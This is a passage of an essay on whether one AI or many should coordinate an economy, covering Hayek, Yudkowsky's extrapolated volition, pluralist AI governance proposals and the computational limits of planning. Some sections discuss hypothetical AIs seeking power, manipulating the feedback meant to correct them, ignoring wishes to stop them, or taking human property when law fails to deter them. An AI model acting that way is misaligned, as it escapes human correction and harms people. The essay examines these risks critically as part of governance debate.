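A headquarters that could obtain all the knowledge might still be unable to think about it all. So Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N identical managers and let H process at most K cafés at a time, with a coordination gain only from those. The weight on a manager's bargain with H changes from 1/6 to (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), while the weight on what she could do alone stays at 1/2. Adding up the incentives of all the managers gives a new condition, under which central ownership wins if

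λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With α = 0.2 it works out as follows.

| Local units (N) | Units that headquarters can process (K) | Central ownership wins if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.22 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 |

A headquarters that can attend to only two cafés out of ten would need an enormous coordination gain. If AI lets it attend to all ten, a gain of a quarter is enough. With λ = 2, it would have to attend to at least seven. When it can attend to every café, the threshold falls towards 1 + α as N grows, so a larger size helps the headquarters. This is the most useful result here for anyone who hopes a single AI could run something as large as an economy.

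These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a low λ doesn't prove that local ownership is better. Central ownership can still be better below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

The larger doubt is that the model may compare the wrong things. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that ten units that deal with each other directly need 90 links, counting each direction, while a hub needs only ten. But users of tin don't need to contact one another, because they all look at one price. The model has no such price. Every version has a hub, and the versions differ only in whether the hub or the managers own the cafés. That describes a franchise well, but Hayek claimed that millions of owners can coordinate without a hub.

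The ban on deals between managers also biases the result somewhat. If M₁ and M₂ could pool their cafés without H, and pooling multiplied the value of their effort by the same λ, the threshold for two cafés would become (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). At α = 0.2 this is 1.75, close to the original formula's 1.6, but at α = 0.5 it is 4, compared with 2.5. So the ban matters little for cafés that depend heavily on their headquarters, but a lot for businesses that could do well on their own.

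The two regimes are also extremes. A real headquarters could own the seven cafés it can handle and leave the other three alone. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's workshop slides, knowledge moves to the centre gradually as K rises. The model has only one round, so a manager's knowledge never goes out of date.

They expect bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they think early evidence from American business supports this. They also consider limits on centralisation. Rare cases leave little data to learn from, the law may require a human judge or pilot, and a rover on Mars cannot wait up to 21 minutes for a reply from Earth. They expect most of these limits to cover a shrinking share of the economy. They respond less convincingly to the suggestion that AI could strengthen local managers just as much. They rely on studies from 2025 in which single AI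 agents beat teams of agents, and those results are about that year's models.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have reservations about what they predict. They warn that concentrated firms can lobby more effectively, that firms whose AI systems search and summarise the news become gatekeepers of public debate, and that people may invest less in education, which democracy needs. They write that how severe these harms are depends less on centralisation itself than on how power is held to account. The model cannot represent these harms because all the parties in it want to increase the same quantity, total earnings. A city that must choose between shorter commutes and more care visits has no such quantity until someone decides how to weigh one against the other.

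### Aims that nobody has to list

One response is to have the AI work out how to count. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher then at the Singularity Institute. The paper describes what a "Friendly" AI should aim at. Yudkowsky considered the proposal unfinished and expected the text to become outdated.

The proposal starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates this with Fred, who must pick one of two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. If a friend who knows this hands him box A, the friend has followed Fred's decision without helping him. To help, the friend has to ask what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

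The AI would do this for everyone by predicting what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were, in words that LessWrong quotes, "more the people we wished we were". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that people converge on.

Suppose residents of a city street oppose a new hostel. Some expect burglaries. If hostels elsewhere have brought none, the AI can drop that objection, because the residents would drop it themselves if they knew. Another resident correctly expects noise. The AI can't drop her objection, so it has to work out whether she and the people who need beds would come to agree if they thought about it for longer.

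This specification is indirect, which is attractive because its author only has to describe a way of finding out what people value. Yudkowsky did not have to decide whether commutes matter more than care visits, or foresee questions that nobody had asked in 2004. Lange's proposal treated facts in roughly the same way, since his board did not know the cost curves and relied on a procedure to make up for that.

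It also leaves room for correction, at least in theory. In a message to a mailing list about AI, Yudkowsky wrote that the extrapolated wishes of humankind might lead to a change in the procedure itself, or to writing something other than a Friendly AI. If people who knew more would not want one AI in charge, an AI that worked as he intended would find that out and act on it. This is probably the best answer a defender of a single system can give to the fear of lock-in. But it depends on the first run being roughly right, because a system that misjudged people's wishes could also misjudge whether they wanted it to stop.

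Lange's board could correct its mistakes by observing shortages, but the AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would have no equivalent feedback from the better-informed people whose wishes it is meant to follow, because those people are hypothetical. Actual people can object, but the AI may believe, perhaps correctly, that they would withdraw the objection if they knew more.

The clause about growing up together is the most demanding part. People form many of their values by living with others, and the AI would have to predict the result of that process without running it. Cosmos Institute makes a similar point about exchange, which it says changes the people who take part. Hayek thought nobody could predict what competition would discover, and a long argument between neighbours may be unpredictable for similar reasons. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the person who specifies the AI's values does not need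 to know people's values, but only because the AI has to know how those values would develop.

Somebody also has to choose the procedure. The same resident could reach one conclusion about the hostel if she knew more and another if she were more the person she wishes to be. The AI also needs an instruction for cases where people's wishes never converge. These are still choices about values, but they are fewer and more abstract than a list of values, and people who disagree about hostels may find it easier to agree on them.

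### Keeping markets as tools

A defender of a single AI can accept nearly everything Hayek said about markets and still want the AI in charge. In the notation used for the city's AI, the AI picks the plan x in the set F that has the highest score W(x). F can include plans such as "let the bakers set their own prices" or "leave the tenants' cleaning rota alone". If the market for bread would score higher than any plan the AI could draw up, the AI will choose the market, so by its own measure it cannot do worse than the market. On this view, Hayek discovered something about which methods work, and a good optimiser would use it, but it would not settle who should have the final say.

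Earlier planners had reasoned this way. Lange's board let bargaining set wages and the price of bread, and *Oskar Lange's Market Socialism*, an essay on his ideas, describes the view that central planners should use market mechanisms as a tool. Hayek thought socialists who proposed such schemes had conceded most of the dispute, since planning was supposed to be better than competition and now relied on it. That was a fair point against socialists who had promised to abolish markets, but it has less force against someone who never promised that and cares only about results.

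The argument also takes some of the force out of Cosmos Institute's warning that a society that dismantles its price system has made an irreversible bet. An AI that keeps markets by default could replace one in a single district, compare the results with those next door, and put it back if they were worse. (A separate case for one authority, that rivals often fail to cooperate when they most need to, does not depend on knowledge at all.)

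But the AI has to choose by its estimate of W(x), which can be wrong. Suppose it considers overriding a market or a custom in 1,000 cases. Because the institutions are mostly good, only 100 of the overrides would help, each gaining 10 units of welfare, and the other 900 would each lose 10. If the AI judges 90% of cases correctly, it carries out 90 helpful overrides and 90 harmful ones, and the gains and losses cancel. At 80% it carries out 80 helpful and 180 harmful ones, for a net loss of 1,000 units. At 95% it gains 500. When gains and losses are of equal size, even an AI cleverer than any human official does no net good unless it is right more often than the institutions are.

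An AI that knew these figures would override only where its evidence was unusually strong. If it were well calibrated, meaning that it knew how often it was right, it would do no harm on average. This reply has force, but it requires the AI to know how reliable its judgment is in cases unlike those it has seen. Kirzner's argument about gaps that nobody suspects applies to that knowledge as much as to any new product.

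The power to override an institution may also damage it, even if the AI never uses that power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model shows how, although they do not use it for this purpose. If headquarters can take a café from its manager whenever it thinks best, her position is the same as if she did not own it. She has no fallback, so the αv/2 term disappears from her incentives and she learns less about her neighbourhood. No gain in coordination offsets this loss when she cannot pass her knowledge to headquarters, which is also when an optimiser would have most reason to leave decisions to her.

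The AI could promise not to interfere, and it might keep its promises better than governments do. But a promise works only if the manager believes the AI will not break it when breaking it looks better. If the AI cannot break the promise, it has given up the final say on that matter. Hayek's argument would then still limit the AI's authority, at least where local knowledge stays local.

An AI needs more than facts to know when to override the market. When a bad harvest doubles the price of bread, people use less of it, which is the response to scarcity that Hayek praised, but poor families also go hungry. Lange counted such effects among the market's disadvantages because the planners would have to deal with them. An AI could predict exactly who will eat less at each price and still need to judge how much that matters compared with saving grain for the spring.

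Customs are more at risk than markets, because what they protect may not appear in W. Suppose the city's carers have always stayed for a cup of tea after finishing their work. If the score is the number of completed visits, the tea is ten wasted minutes, and an AI that keeps every institution that works will have no evidence that this one does. An AI with a broader specification might keep the tea, and one of Yudkowsky's kind might work out that people would want it kept. The custom survives only if the AI already understands what it is for, or has a reason to leave alone some things it does not understand.

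## The case for many AIs under plural institutions

If carers and the people they visit could set an AI's aims themselves, nobody would have to explain the carers' cup of tea to it. Several researchers, and at least one AI company, want AI to develop in roughly this way. They extend Hayek's argument from facts to values. On this view, people's values are also dispersed, differ from place to place and change as people live together. If that is right, any single value specification will be wrong for many of the people who live under it, and AI builders should instead aim for arrangements that let people with different values live side by side.

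### Would people agree in the end?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, trace the search for one specification to an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, free from bias and coercion, would reach the same correct beliefs, values or plans. Their main example of a proposal that relies on it is coherent extrapolated volition. They call it an axiom because they think people can accept or reject it, like Euclid's parallel postulate. Replacing that postulate gives a different but consistent geometry, and they think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, but the opinions in the paper are their own.

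Their main reason for dropping it is that deep disagreements seem to persist despite education, information and time to think. Some people think a fair division gives everyone the same, while others think shares should depend on need, effort or rank. A city would order its housing list differently under each view. People also disagree about what makes an argument good. If one community wants repeatable experiments and another defers to scripture or its elders, a discussion between them may never end because they don't agree on what would settle it.

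Leibo and colleagues also argue that people follow many rules without knowing what the rules do. Neighbours may punish breaches of pointless and important rules alike, so nobody can easily tell which rules hold cooperation together. Leibo and colleagues infer, partly from experiments on how traditional technology improves, that culture develops at least in part by means other than reasoned discussion. An AI that extrapolates from people's reasons could therefore miss what a rule does if nobody can explain it. They also raise the political concern that whoever chooses the ideal way of reasoning decides whose views count as errors, and may feel entitled to override them.

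The case for convergence is stronger than this suggests. Some disagreements about values rest on factual mistakes, as with the residents who opposed a hostel because they expected burglaries. Leibo and colleagues themselves explain that the idea is appealing because, if there is a right answer, an AI that found it would not inherit the errors and quarrels of the people who happened to train it. Their evidence also tests convergence only weakly, because nobody has observed people with unlimited time, full information and no bias. Yudkowsky's proposal also does not require complete agreement. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed only on preventing famine and plague, an AI could act on those wishes alone.

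The alternative also relies on some agreement. Leibo and colleagues want to stop asking how to align AI with human values and ask instead, "How can we live together?" But a group that wants to convert or expel its neighbours has no interest in that question. Leibo and colleagues accept that pluralism often depends on widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, which they regard as products of history rather than timeless truths. So the two sides seem to differ mostly over how much people would agree on. Leibo and colleagues say researchers should study this empirically, which seems right.

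They weaken their case by extending it to facts. They think standards of evidence are as much a product of culture as any other norm, so they don't assume convergence on any kind of question. But if two of a city's AIs disagree about whether an underpass floods, one of them may send a bus into the water. The argument is stronger later, when they allow that better information can settle some disputes while others come from incompatible values.

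### Four principles

The first principle, *contextual grounding*, is that an AI should have information about its situation, such as where it is, who is present and what its role is. Leibo and colleagues point out that a model that can't tell a quiet library from a busy casino has to behave everywhere as if it were in the library. The information is often private, so they also want strong controls on where it goes.

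*Community customization* lets the people who use an AI shape its norms within limits that apply to everyone. A Jewish care home could have its AI schedule nothing optional on the Sabbath, while the home next door asks for extra visits at weekends. *Continual adaptation* means the AI keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release. If residents who once liked cheerful reminders start telling it to drop them, it should stop without waiting for its developer to train a new version.

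Under *polycentric governance*, users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some matters. A user might choose the AI's tone, the developer of a housing app might stop the AI from giving medical advice, and a regulator might set privacy rules that bind both the user and the developer.

These principles support many value specifications more clearly than they support many deciding systems. Leibo and colleagues argue that one system for every setting would be bland, however capable, because it would have to suit the least forgiving setting. But a system with good contextual grounding would know when it was in the casino and could adjust. They also accept that many specialised AIs could branch off from one base model, the general model that a developer trains first. Their better argument for many systems is that they expect capable agents, human or artificial, to seek power and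 doubt that anyone can train this out of all of them, so they would rather build institutions that stop any one agent or coalition from overwhelming the rest. A powerful AI might still manipulate the feedback that is supposed to correct it. They say only that feedback should be decentralised and should get stronger under attack, and they don't give a design that does this.

### Law-abiding strangers

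In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. He asks readers to imagine that they have to emigrate. They would look for a country with people they already like, demand for their skills, cheap goods and protection from thieves, and would hardly choose one by reading a survey of the inhabitants' values.

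Hanson allows some exceptions. A keen hiker might prefer newcomers who don't crowd the trails, and a diner might prefer ones who share his tastes, because more local shops will stock what he likes. In a democracy, natives may also care how newcomers vote. But he thinks peace and productivity usually matter more. As long as robots are about as capable as people, the two can trade. Once robots are far more capable, people will be like retirees who have little to sell and live on their savings, and they will need neighbours who respect their property.

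Governing AIs by law takes less knowledge than fully specifying their values, because people only have to work out what an AI must not do to others, not everything it should want. Outsiders can also check compliance more easily. An inspector can find out whether a bus company's drivers took their legal rest breaks, but not whether the company weighs safety against profit exactly as the public would.

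On the other hand, AIs that cared about people's wellbeing would do more for them than AIs that only traded with them, especially once people had nothing left to sell. One of Hanson's readers objected that engineers who can make an AI value obedience to law can presumably give it other values too. So obedience to law is more attractive as a safeguard in case engineers get those other values wrong than as a substitute for them.

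That protection has to work against AIs that could break the law and get away with it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong essay by a doubter whom Hanson partly won over, begins with a simple calculation. At first glance, a powerful AI gains by taking someone's property if

V − C > H,

where V is what the property is worth, C is the cost of stealing it, and H is the value of anything the owner might produce with it. If V is 100 and H is 5, theft pays unless C is at least 95.

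Hanson hopes the AIs will use the same law among themselves as they use with people, which could make C large. Suppose an AI's dealings with other AIs under that law are worth 20,000 to it, and robbing a person adds one percentage point to the chance that the law collapses. The expected loss is 200, so the AI leaves the property alone. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson made the similar point that short people could try to kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall.

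But the AIs might keep a law that protects only AIs, which would eliminate the expected loss of 200. Human legal systems have protected property and enforced contracts while allowing slavery. Hanson notes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography and culture. His argument therefore depends on people and AIs living and trading closely enough that neither can easily exclude the other from the law's protection.

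### A price for diesel fumes

Hanson expects law to keep the peace and trade to handle most other matters. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, describes how AI could extend trade to conflicts that governments now settle by regulation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because someone has to find everyone affected, negotiate terms and enforce them. Krier thinks personal AI agents could do, for pennies, work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees.

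In one of his examples, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child has asthma. The parents' agent announces a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares the "clean air fee" for the street with the cost of another route. If the parents ask $2 and 29 other households ask 5 cents each, the fee is $3.45. A truck would then take a detour that costs $3, but pay the fee if the detour costs $6. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero.

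A ban would stop both trucks, and having no rule would let both through. The fee stops only one, even though nobody knows both how much the fumes matter to the family and how much the detour matters to the firm. It works like the price in Hayek's tin market, but for something that had no price before.

The scheme runs into trouble when one person can block everyone else. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners. Nine would accept $10,000 and one would accept $30,000, but any of them could demand $1 million. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest sum she would take, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The developer pays the owners at a common price if it accepts the offer. Krier argues that owners then do best by entering their true minimum, since a padded figure can prevent the deal but can't increase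 the payment.

This does not quite work if all ten must agree. The common price must then be at least the highest entry, which is $30,000 if everyone is honest. An owner who believes the project is worth $500,000 to the developer might enter $45,000, and if she is right, everyone gets $45,000. Owners could safely be honest if the developer named the price and each owner could only accept or refuse, but the developer would then have a reason to start with a low offer.

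Krier adds a second remedy, a "Harberger-style tax" under which owners regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim. At 1% a year, someone who says her house is worth $10 million would pay $100,000 annually. He would also make owners who veto a project compensate the people who lose by it, such as tenants who go on paying higher rents. The tax would deter bluffing, but it would also fall on an owner who truthfully says she would not leave her home for less.

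Wealth causes a more serious problem. If families on a poor street would accept 10 cents for the fumes and families on a rich street ask $10, the trucks will use the poor street, even though the fumes do the same harm to children on both. Krier recognises this and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash now. It also matters who holds the rights at the start. If trucks have the right to drive anywhere, the parents of the child with asthma must pay them to stay away, and they may not have $2 to spare for every truck.

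He suggests that governments could give everyone a basic agent or an allowance of computing credits, and that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluter within moments. With a good agent, a poor family could bargain as skilfully as a rich one, but it would still have less to bargain with. He would also settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of bids. That answers more of the objection, but somebody has to decide which questions go to a vote.

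Making bargaining easier can also destroy information. A reader commented on Krier's essay that AI has made it trivial to send tailored job applications, which makes it harder to match people to jobs. The effort an application used to take was evidence that the applicant wanted the job.

### Models that users train

An agent of this kind learns its user's wishes, but the model underneath may still come from a distant company. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the July 2026 essay that Cafe Hayek quoted on central planning, argues that people should be able to train the model itself. It applies the arguments of Hayek and Polanyi to the know-how of chefs and shopkeepers. The company says that AI can advance on its own in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and the rules are open to everyone, but that in most other work it has to stay close to the people who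 hold the knowledge. The essay cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought craftsmen back to its automated production lines so that people would keep the skills needed to teach the machines.

Thinking Machines then makes the same argument about values, which it says "reside in the heads of individual people". Today each lab uses its last flagship model to generate training data for the next one and to judge the results, so everyone receives the same character. The company wants users to change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because it thinks written instructions change surface behavior but not deeper habits. If instructions could change those habits, attackers could use instructions to change them too. The company also fears that a single place for setting AI's values would attract anyone seeking power.

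Thinking Machines builds the tools for this kind of training and says openly that it benefits when customers use what sets them apart, whereas a lab with one model for everyone gains by absorbing those differences. The argument could be right, but the company would have reason to make it even if it were wrong, and the essay gives no measurements of how much more retraining changes a model's values than instructions do.

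Hayek's argument supports only part of the proposal. Training models locally would bring AI closer to local knowledge, but it wouldn't spread news of a tin shortage among a thousand separately trained restaurant models. That would still require prices or something like them.

Who trains the models also matters. Thinking Machines often presents organisations as the models' owners. A care company that trains its own model might put in its managers' values rather than those of the carers or the people they visit, and the cup of tea could disappear as quickly as under a single city AI. The advantage of having many AIs is that another care company might keep the tea, and people who valued it could switch if they had a choice.

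### Packages of values, and the law

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers supply a variety of base models that many cultures could adapt. Charities, professional bodies and firms would build packages of norms on top of these models, and communities and individuals would choose among the packages and adjust them. For example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity instead of writing a specification from scratch.

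The paper, from May 2026, argues that central control may be tolerable for preventing harm but not for promoting a good life, because what makes a life good varies too much and depends on local knowledge. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, it doesn't assume that people's ideas of a good life would ever converge. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research by Sorensen and others in which models gave less varied answers after the usual alignment training and matched the spread of human answers less closely. So this training may remove some of the diversity that these layers are supposed to restore.

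A market in packages gives the choice to the person selecting the package, who may not be the only person it affects. The homeschooling package serves the parent's values, and the child can't switch to another. Laukkonen and colleagues want groups to be able to split off and leave, and they would build in values that protect liberty and pluralism. They admit that some cultures reject those values, and that choosing these values is a moral decision that no optimisation can avoid.

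The charity that writes the package is also unelected. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, January 2026) draws instead on law, which has more public authority. It proposes, among other things, designing AI systems to follow the laws that would apply if the systems were people. An AI that writes advertisements would not make fraudulent claims, and one that builds a website would respect copyright.

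Hanson valued law because it lets parties with different aims live in peace. Kolt and colleagues also value how democracies make it. Legislatures and courts work largely in public and give reasons, while companies write most of the rules that AI systems now follow. Courts have tested legal rules in real disputes, so the law contains far more detail than a company's list of principles. When a legislature amends the law, nobody has to draft a new value specification, though engineers still have to update the AI. In this proposal the law, an evolved institution, supplies some of the AI's aims, whereas a planner who keeps markets uses them only as tools.

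Kolt and colleagues call the law a "lower bound" because it leaves out most of what a community values. For example, no statute requires a carer to stay for tea. Someone must also decide which country's law applies when the server, the user and the injured person are in three different countries. Legislators usually expect imperfect enforcement, but a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit would obey it even with a dying passenger on board.

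Unjust laws are the hardest case. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI must refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery, but they also warn that AIs which choose their own laws could erode the rule of law. They suggest international human rights as one possible guide. Any guide must come from outside the law the AI is refusing to follow, so an AI that only obeyed local law could be dangerous under a bad government. AI systems may also come to help write the laws, and would then shape the rules meant to restrain them.

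### What stays common to everyone

Each of these designs leaves some decisions to users or communities and fixes others for everyone.

| Design | What people can vary | What stays common |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Norms for each setting | Safety limits in a shared base model, wider social rules |
| Hanson in Overcoming Bias | What each AI wants | A law of property and a way to settle disputes |
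| Krier | The price and terms of each deal | Property, contract and criminal law, starting rights, bans on catastrophic acts |
| Thinking Machines | The know-how and values in each model | The model the company trains before customers change it |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Packages of norms and personal settings | Safety limits, protection for pluralism |
| Kolt and colleagues | Whatever the law leaves open | The applicable law, and a rule for choosing between laws |

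Even a better design would need the common part. Krier accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen, so the state has to forbid it. If a trucking company agrees to the clean air fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to be able to make it pay. This does not require a singleton, since many states can each enforce their own rules. But the rules are still a value specification. Someone who thinks quiet matters more than the freedom to make noise will not regard the starting rights as neutral, even if people can trade them freely afterwards.

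These common rules leave far more open than a plan for a whole city does, and people can already change many of them. A legislature can amend property law, and a court can reinterpret it. The base model is different because a company decides how to train it, and a mistake about values in that training can pass to every AI that others build on it, as it would to the million copies of one household AI.

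Laukkonen and colleagues want several base models partly for this reason, while Krier expects many agents to descend from a few. With only a few base models, communities would have to notice an inherited mistake and have tools that change the model deeply enough to remove it.

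## Is the obstacle computation, communication or honesty?

Whether one AI runs a city or many AIs bargain under shared rules, something has to turn what people know and want into decisions about who gets what. Computing power helps with only part of that job. A planner with an unlimited computer could still fail because people would have to send it more information than they can produce, or because they gain by sending it false information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's K, the number of cafés a headquarters can process, does not separate these problems. (Knowledge that nobody can report, because it is tacit or not yet discovered, is a further problem.)

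### How long a plan takes to compute

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that planners could write many of their problems as *linear programs*, which maximise a weighted sum within a set of limits. Suppose a workshop has 100 boards and 60 hours of labour. A table takes four boards and two hours, and a chair takes one board and one hour. If the planner scores a table at 5 and a chair at 2, the program looks for the numbers of tables t and chairs c that

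maximise 5t + 2c, where 4t + c ≤ 100 and 2t + c ≤ 60.

The best plan is 20 of each, which scores 140. The solution also gives shadow prices, which show that one more board would add 0.5 to the score and one more hour would add 1.5. A program for a whole economy has the same form but with far more goods and limits.

In the essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how long such a program would take for the Soviet economy. The best guarantee he knew of put the number of arithmetic steps in proportion to

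(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of variables, m is the number of limits and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the steps grow as n^3.5, so a thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher plan saves little, because ε enters only through a logarithm.

By one estimate, the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve an optimization problem with that many variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, the plan would have 12 billion variables and, even starting from Shalizi's one second, would take about 1,000 years to compute.

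A large modern machine changes that figure a great deal. The American supercomputer Frontier performs about 10^18 operations a second, roughly 10 million times as many as a 2012 desktop, assuming the desktop performed 10^11. Newer machines are faster, but a factor of two or three matters little here.

| What the plan tells apart | Variables | Desktop of 2012 | Machine with 10^18 operations a second |
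|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 12 million | 1 second | Under a millionth of a second |
| Products in 1,000 places | 12 billion | 1,000 years | 53 minutes |
| Products in 1,000 places at 1,000 dates | 12 trillion | 32 trillion years | 3 million years |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that every processor works at full speed on the same program. In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi doubted that this was possible. As far as he knew, such programs split easily among processors only if their limits have a special structure, which an economy has no obvious reason to have. But in 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the number of steps need only grow as about n^2.37. Starting from the same one second, that would cut the 1,000 years to five months even on the old desktop, although their method is not practical at this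 scale.

### The case that planning is easy to compute

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell think detailed planning is quite feasible. In *Against Hayek* (2007), they start from a list of final goods and work out everything needed to make them. In their example, people want 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Bread takes corn and coal, corn takes seed and iron tools, and iron takes more coal, so each estimate of the totals reveals further needs. After 20 rounds of estimates, the totals settle at 34,896 tons of coal, 3,708 of iron and 1,667 of corn. A cheap computer from 2004 did the same kind of calculation for a million products in 68 seconds. The calculation is quick because each product uses only a few others directly.

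Shalizi had a good objection to an earlier version of this method, which is that it only adds up the resources needed for a plan somebody has already chosen. If steel can come from an electric furnace or a blast furnace, the planner still has to decide how much to make in each, and the best split depends on what electricity and coal are worth elsewhere.

Later work does address that choice. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, report that Cockshott, extrapolating from test economies with few variables, projected that a supercomputer could plan five years of an economy with 200 million products in 22 minutes. They also concede that Dapprich's own model plans for whole sectors and leaves out particular firms and places, the detail that made Shalizi's estimate so large. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*,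 aimed to plan for individual factories and citizens, and found that ordinary hardware could easily handle 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones.

Estimates for sharing out finished goods vary even more. Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that the 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to find the best way to divide 80,000 goods among six billion people. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, used a better method and got about five minutes on a single supercomputer. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, replied that Cottrell had assumed each good's value is independent of the others, whereas a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. They let each good's value depend on every other good and raised the number of goods to the 373 million on sale at Amazon. On a machine like Frontier, they found, the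 calculation would take 108,529 years, or under a day with 59,272 goods.

Their larger figure includes the effect of a baseball bat on the value of a printer cartridge. If each good affected only 100 others, the same arithmetic would give about eleven days. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how closely the parts of an economy depend on each other, which faster machines don't settle.

### Lumpy choices, uncertain news and markets

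Linear programs are fairly easy to solve because any mixture of two workable plans is also workable. Many real choices can't be mixed this way. A city can run a bus line or not, but half a line is useless. With 50 possible lines there are about 10^15 combinations, and each further line doubles the number. Mathematicians call such problems *non-convex*, and nobody knows a general method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Shalizi points out that fixed costs make them common, since a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few people are on board. Good software often finds a nearly optimal plan, but nobody can count on that for a whole economy.

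Uncertainty multiplies the work in a similar way. A full plan has to cover every sequence of news that might arrive. If each week can bring good or bad news, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten weeks and about 4.5 × 10^15 after a year. A planner can simplify by making a new plan each week, but following this week's plan may close off options the planner would need next week.

These limits apply to markets too. Cockshott and Cottrell observe that if the work of finding a perfect balance of prices grows exponentially with the number of people, the people can't do it either, since their combined brainpower grows only in proportion to their number. Markets only approximate a balance, which is easier. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which people trading in pairs come close to a balance in about n² log(1/ε) steps, far fewer than any central method known in 2012. But the result depends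 on who happens to trade with whom, and may be some way from the best one.

A central AI could also settle for a good plan rather than the best one, and it would only have to do better than the market. Computation is therefore a smaller problem for it than communication or honesty. Lange proposed that a planning board set prices and leave the rest to managers. This would not reduce the computation if the board calculated the prices itself, because, as far as anyone knew when Shalizi wrote, the right prices are as hard to compute as the plan.

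The planner also needs data to compute with. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. On a scale where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the better market 0.27. But the simulation gave the planner a table of what every industry needs from every other. The market's firms did not use this table, and in a real economy people would have to send it to the planner. In a representative run, 41% of the sectors also had no firm. Fernández Salguero lists these advantages and does not claim that planning is better.

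### What people would have to send

Now suppose that computing power is unlimited and everyone is honest. The economists Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter asked how many numbers people must exchange to verify that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. One way is to announce prices and a trade for each person, and have each person check that she would choose that trade at those prices. With N people and L goods, this takes N × (L − 1) numbers, because the last price and the last trades follow from the others. For 1,000 people and 100 goods, that is 99,000.

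Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that in standard economies no method can find an efficient allocation by communicating fewer numbers than competitive pricing does, as Segal (2006) summarises the result. Standard economies have divisible goods and people who like mixtures of goods at least as well as extremes. The method must also be continuous, which rules out packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits. James Jordan later proved that competitive pricing is the only method that uses so few numbers and leaves nobody worse off than without trade.

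These theorems make Hayek's story about tin precise. But they are about checking an answer, and finding the right prices may take many rounds of messages. They also don't specify who announces the prices, so Lange's board could use the same short messages.

Pricing each good separately can fail when goods come in whole units. Suppose a city has two adjoining flats. A care provider wants both, for a resident and a live-in carer, and values the pair at 10 but either flat alone at nothing. A tenant values either flat at 6 and has no use for a second. The provider should get both, but no separate prices for the flats achieve this. The tenant rents neither flat only if each costs at least 6, so the pair would cost at least 12, which is more than the provider would pay. Charging 7 for one flat and 8 for the pair works.

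Nisan and Segal proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (2006) that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. In general these prices are for whole bundles and can differ from person to person. So a central AI whose questions established the best allocation would also have found supporting prices, even if it never mentioned them. This holds even if everyone answers honestly.

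The difficulty is the number of bundles. Thirty flats can form 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 bundles, and in the worst case a procedure must communicate a price for every one, even with only two bidders. Nisan and Segal thought a billion numbers were too many for any human or machine to handle. A machine can now store them in about four gigabytes, but a housing manager who valued one bundle a second would need 34 years to value them all. Sixty flats would form more than 10^18 bundles.

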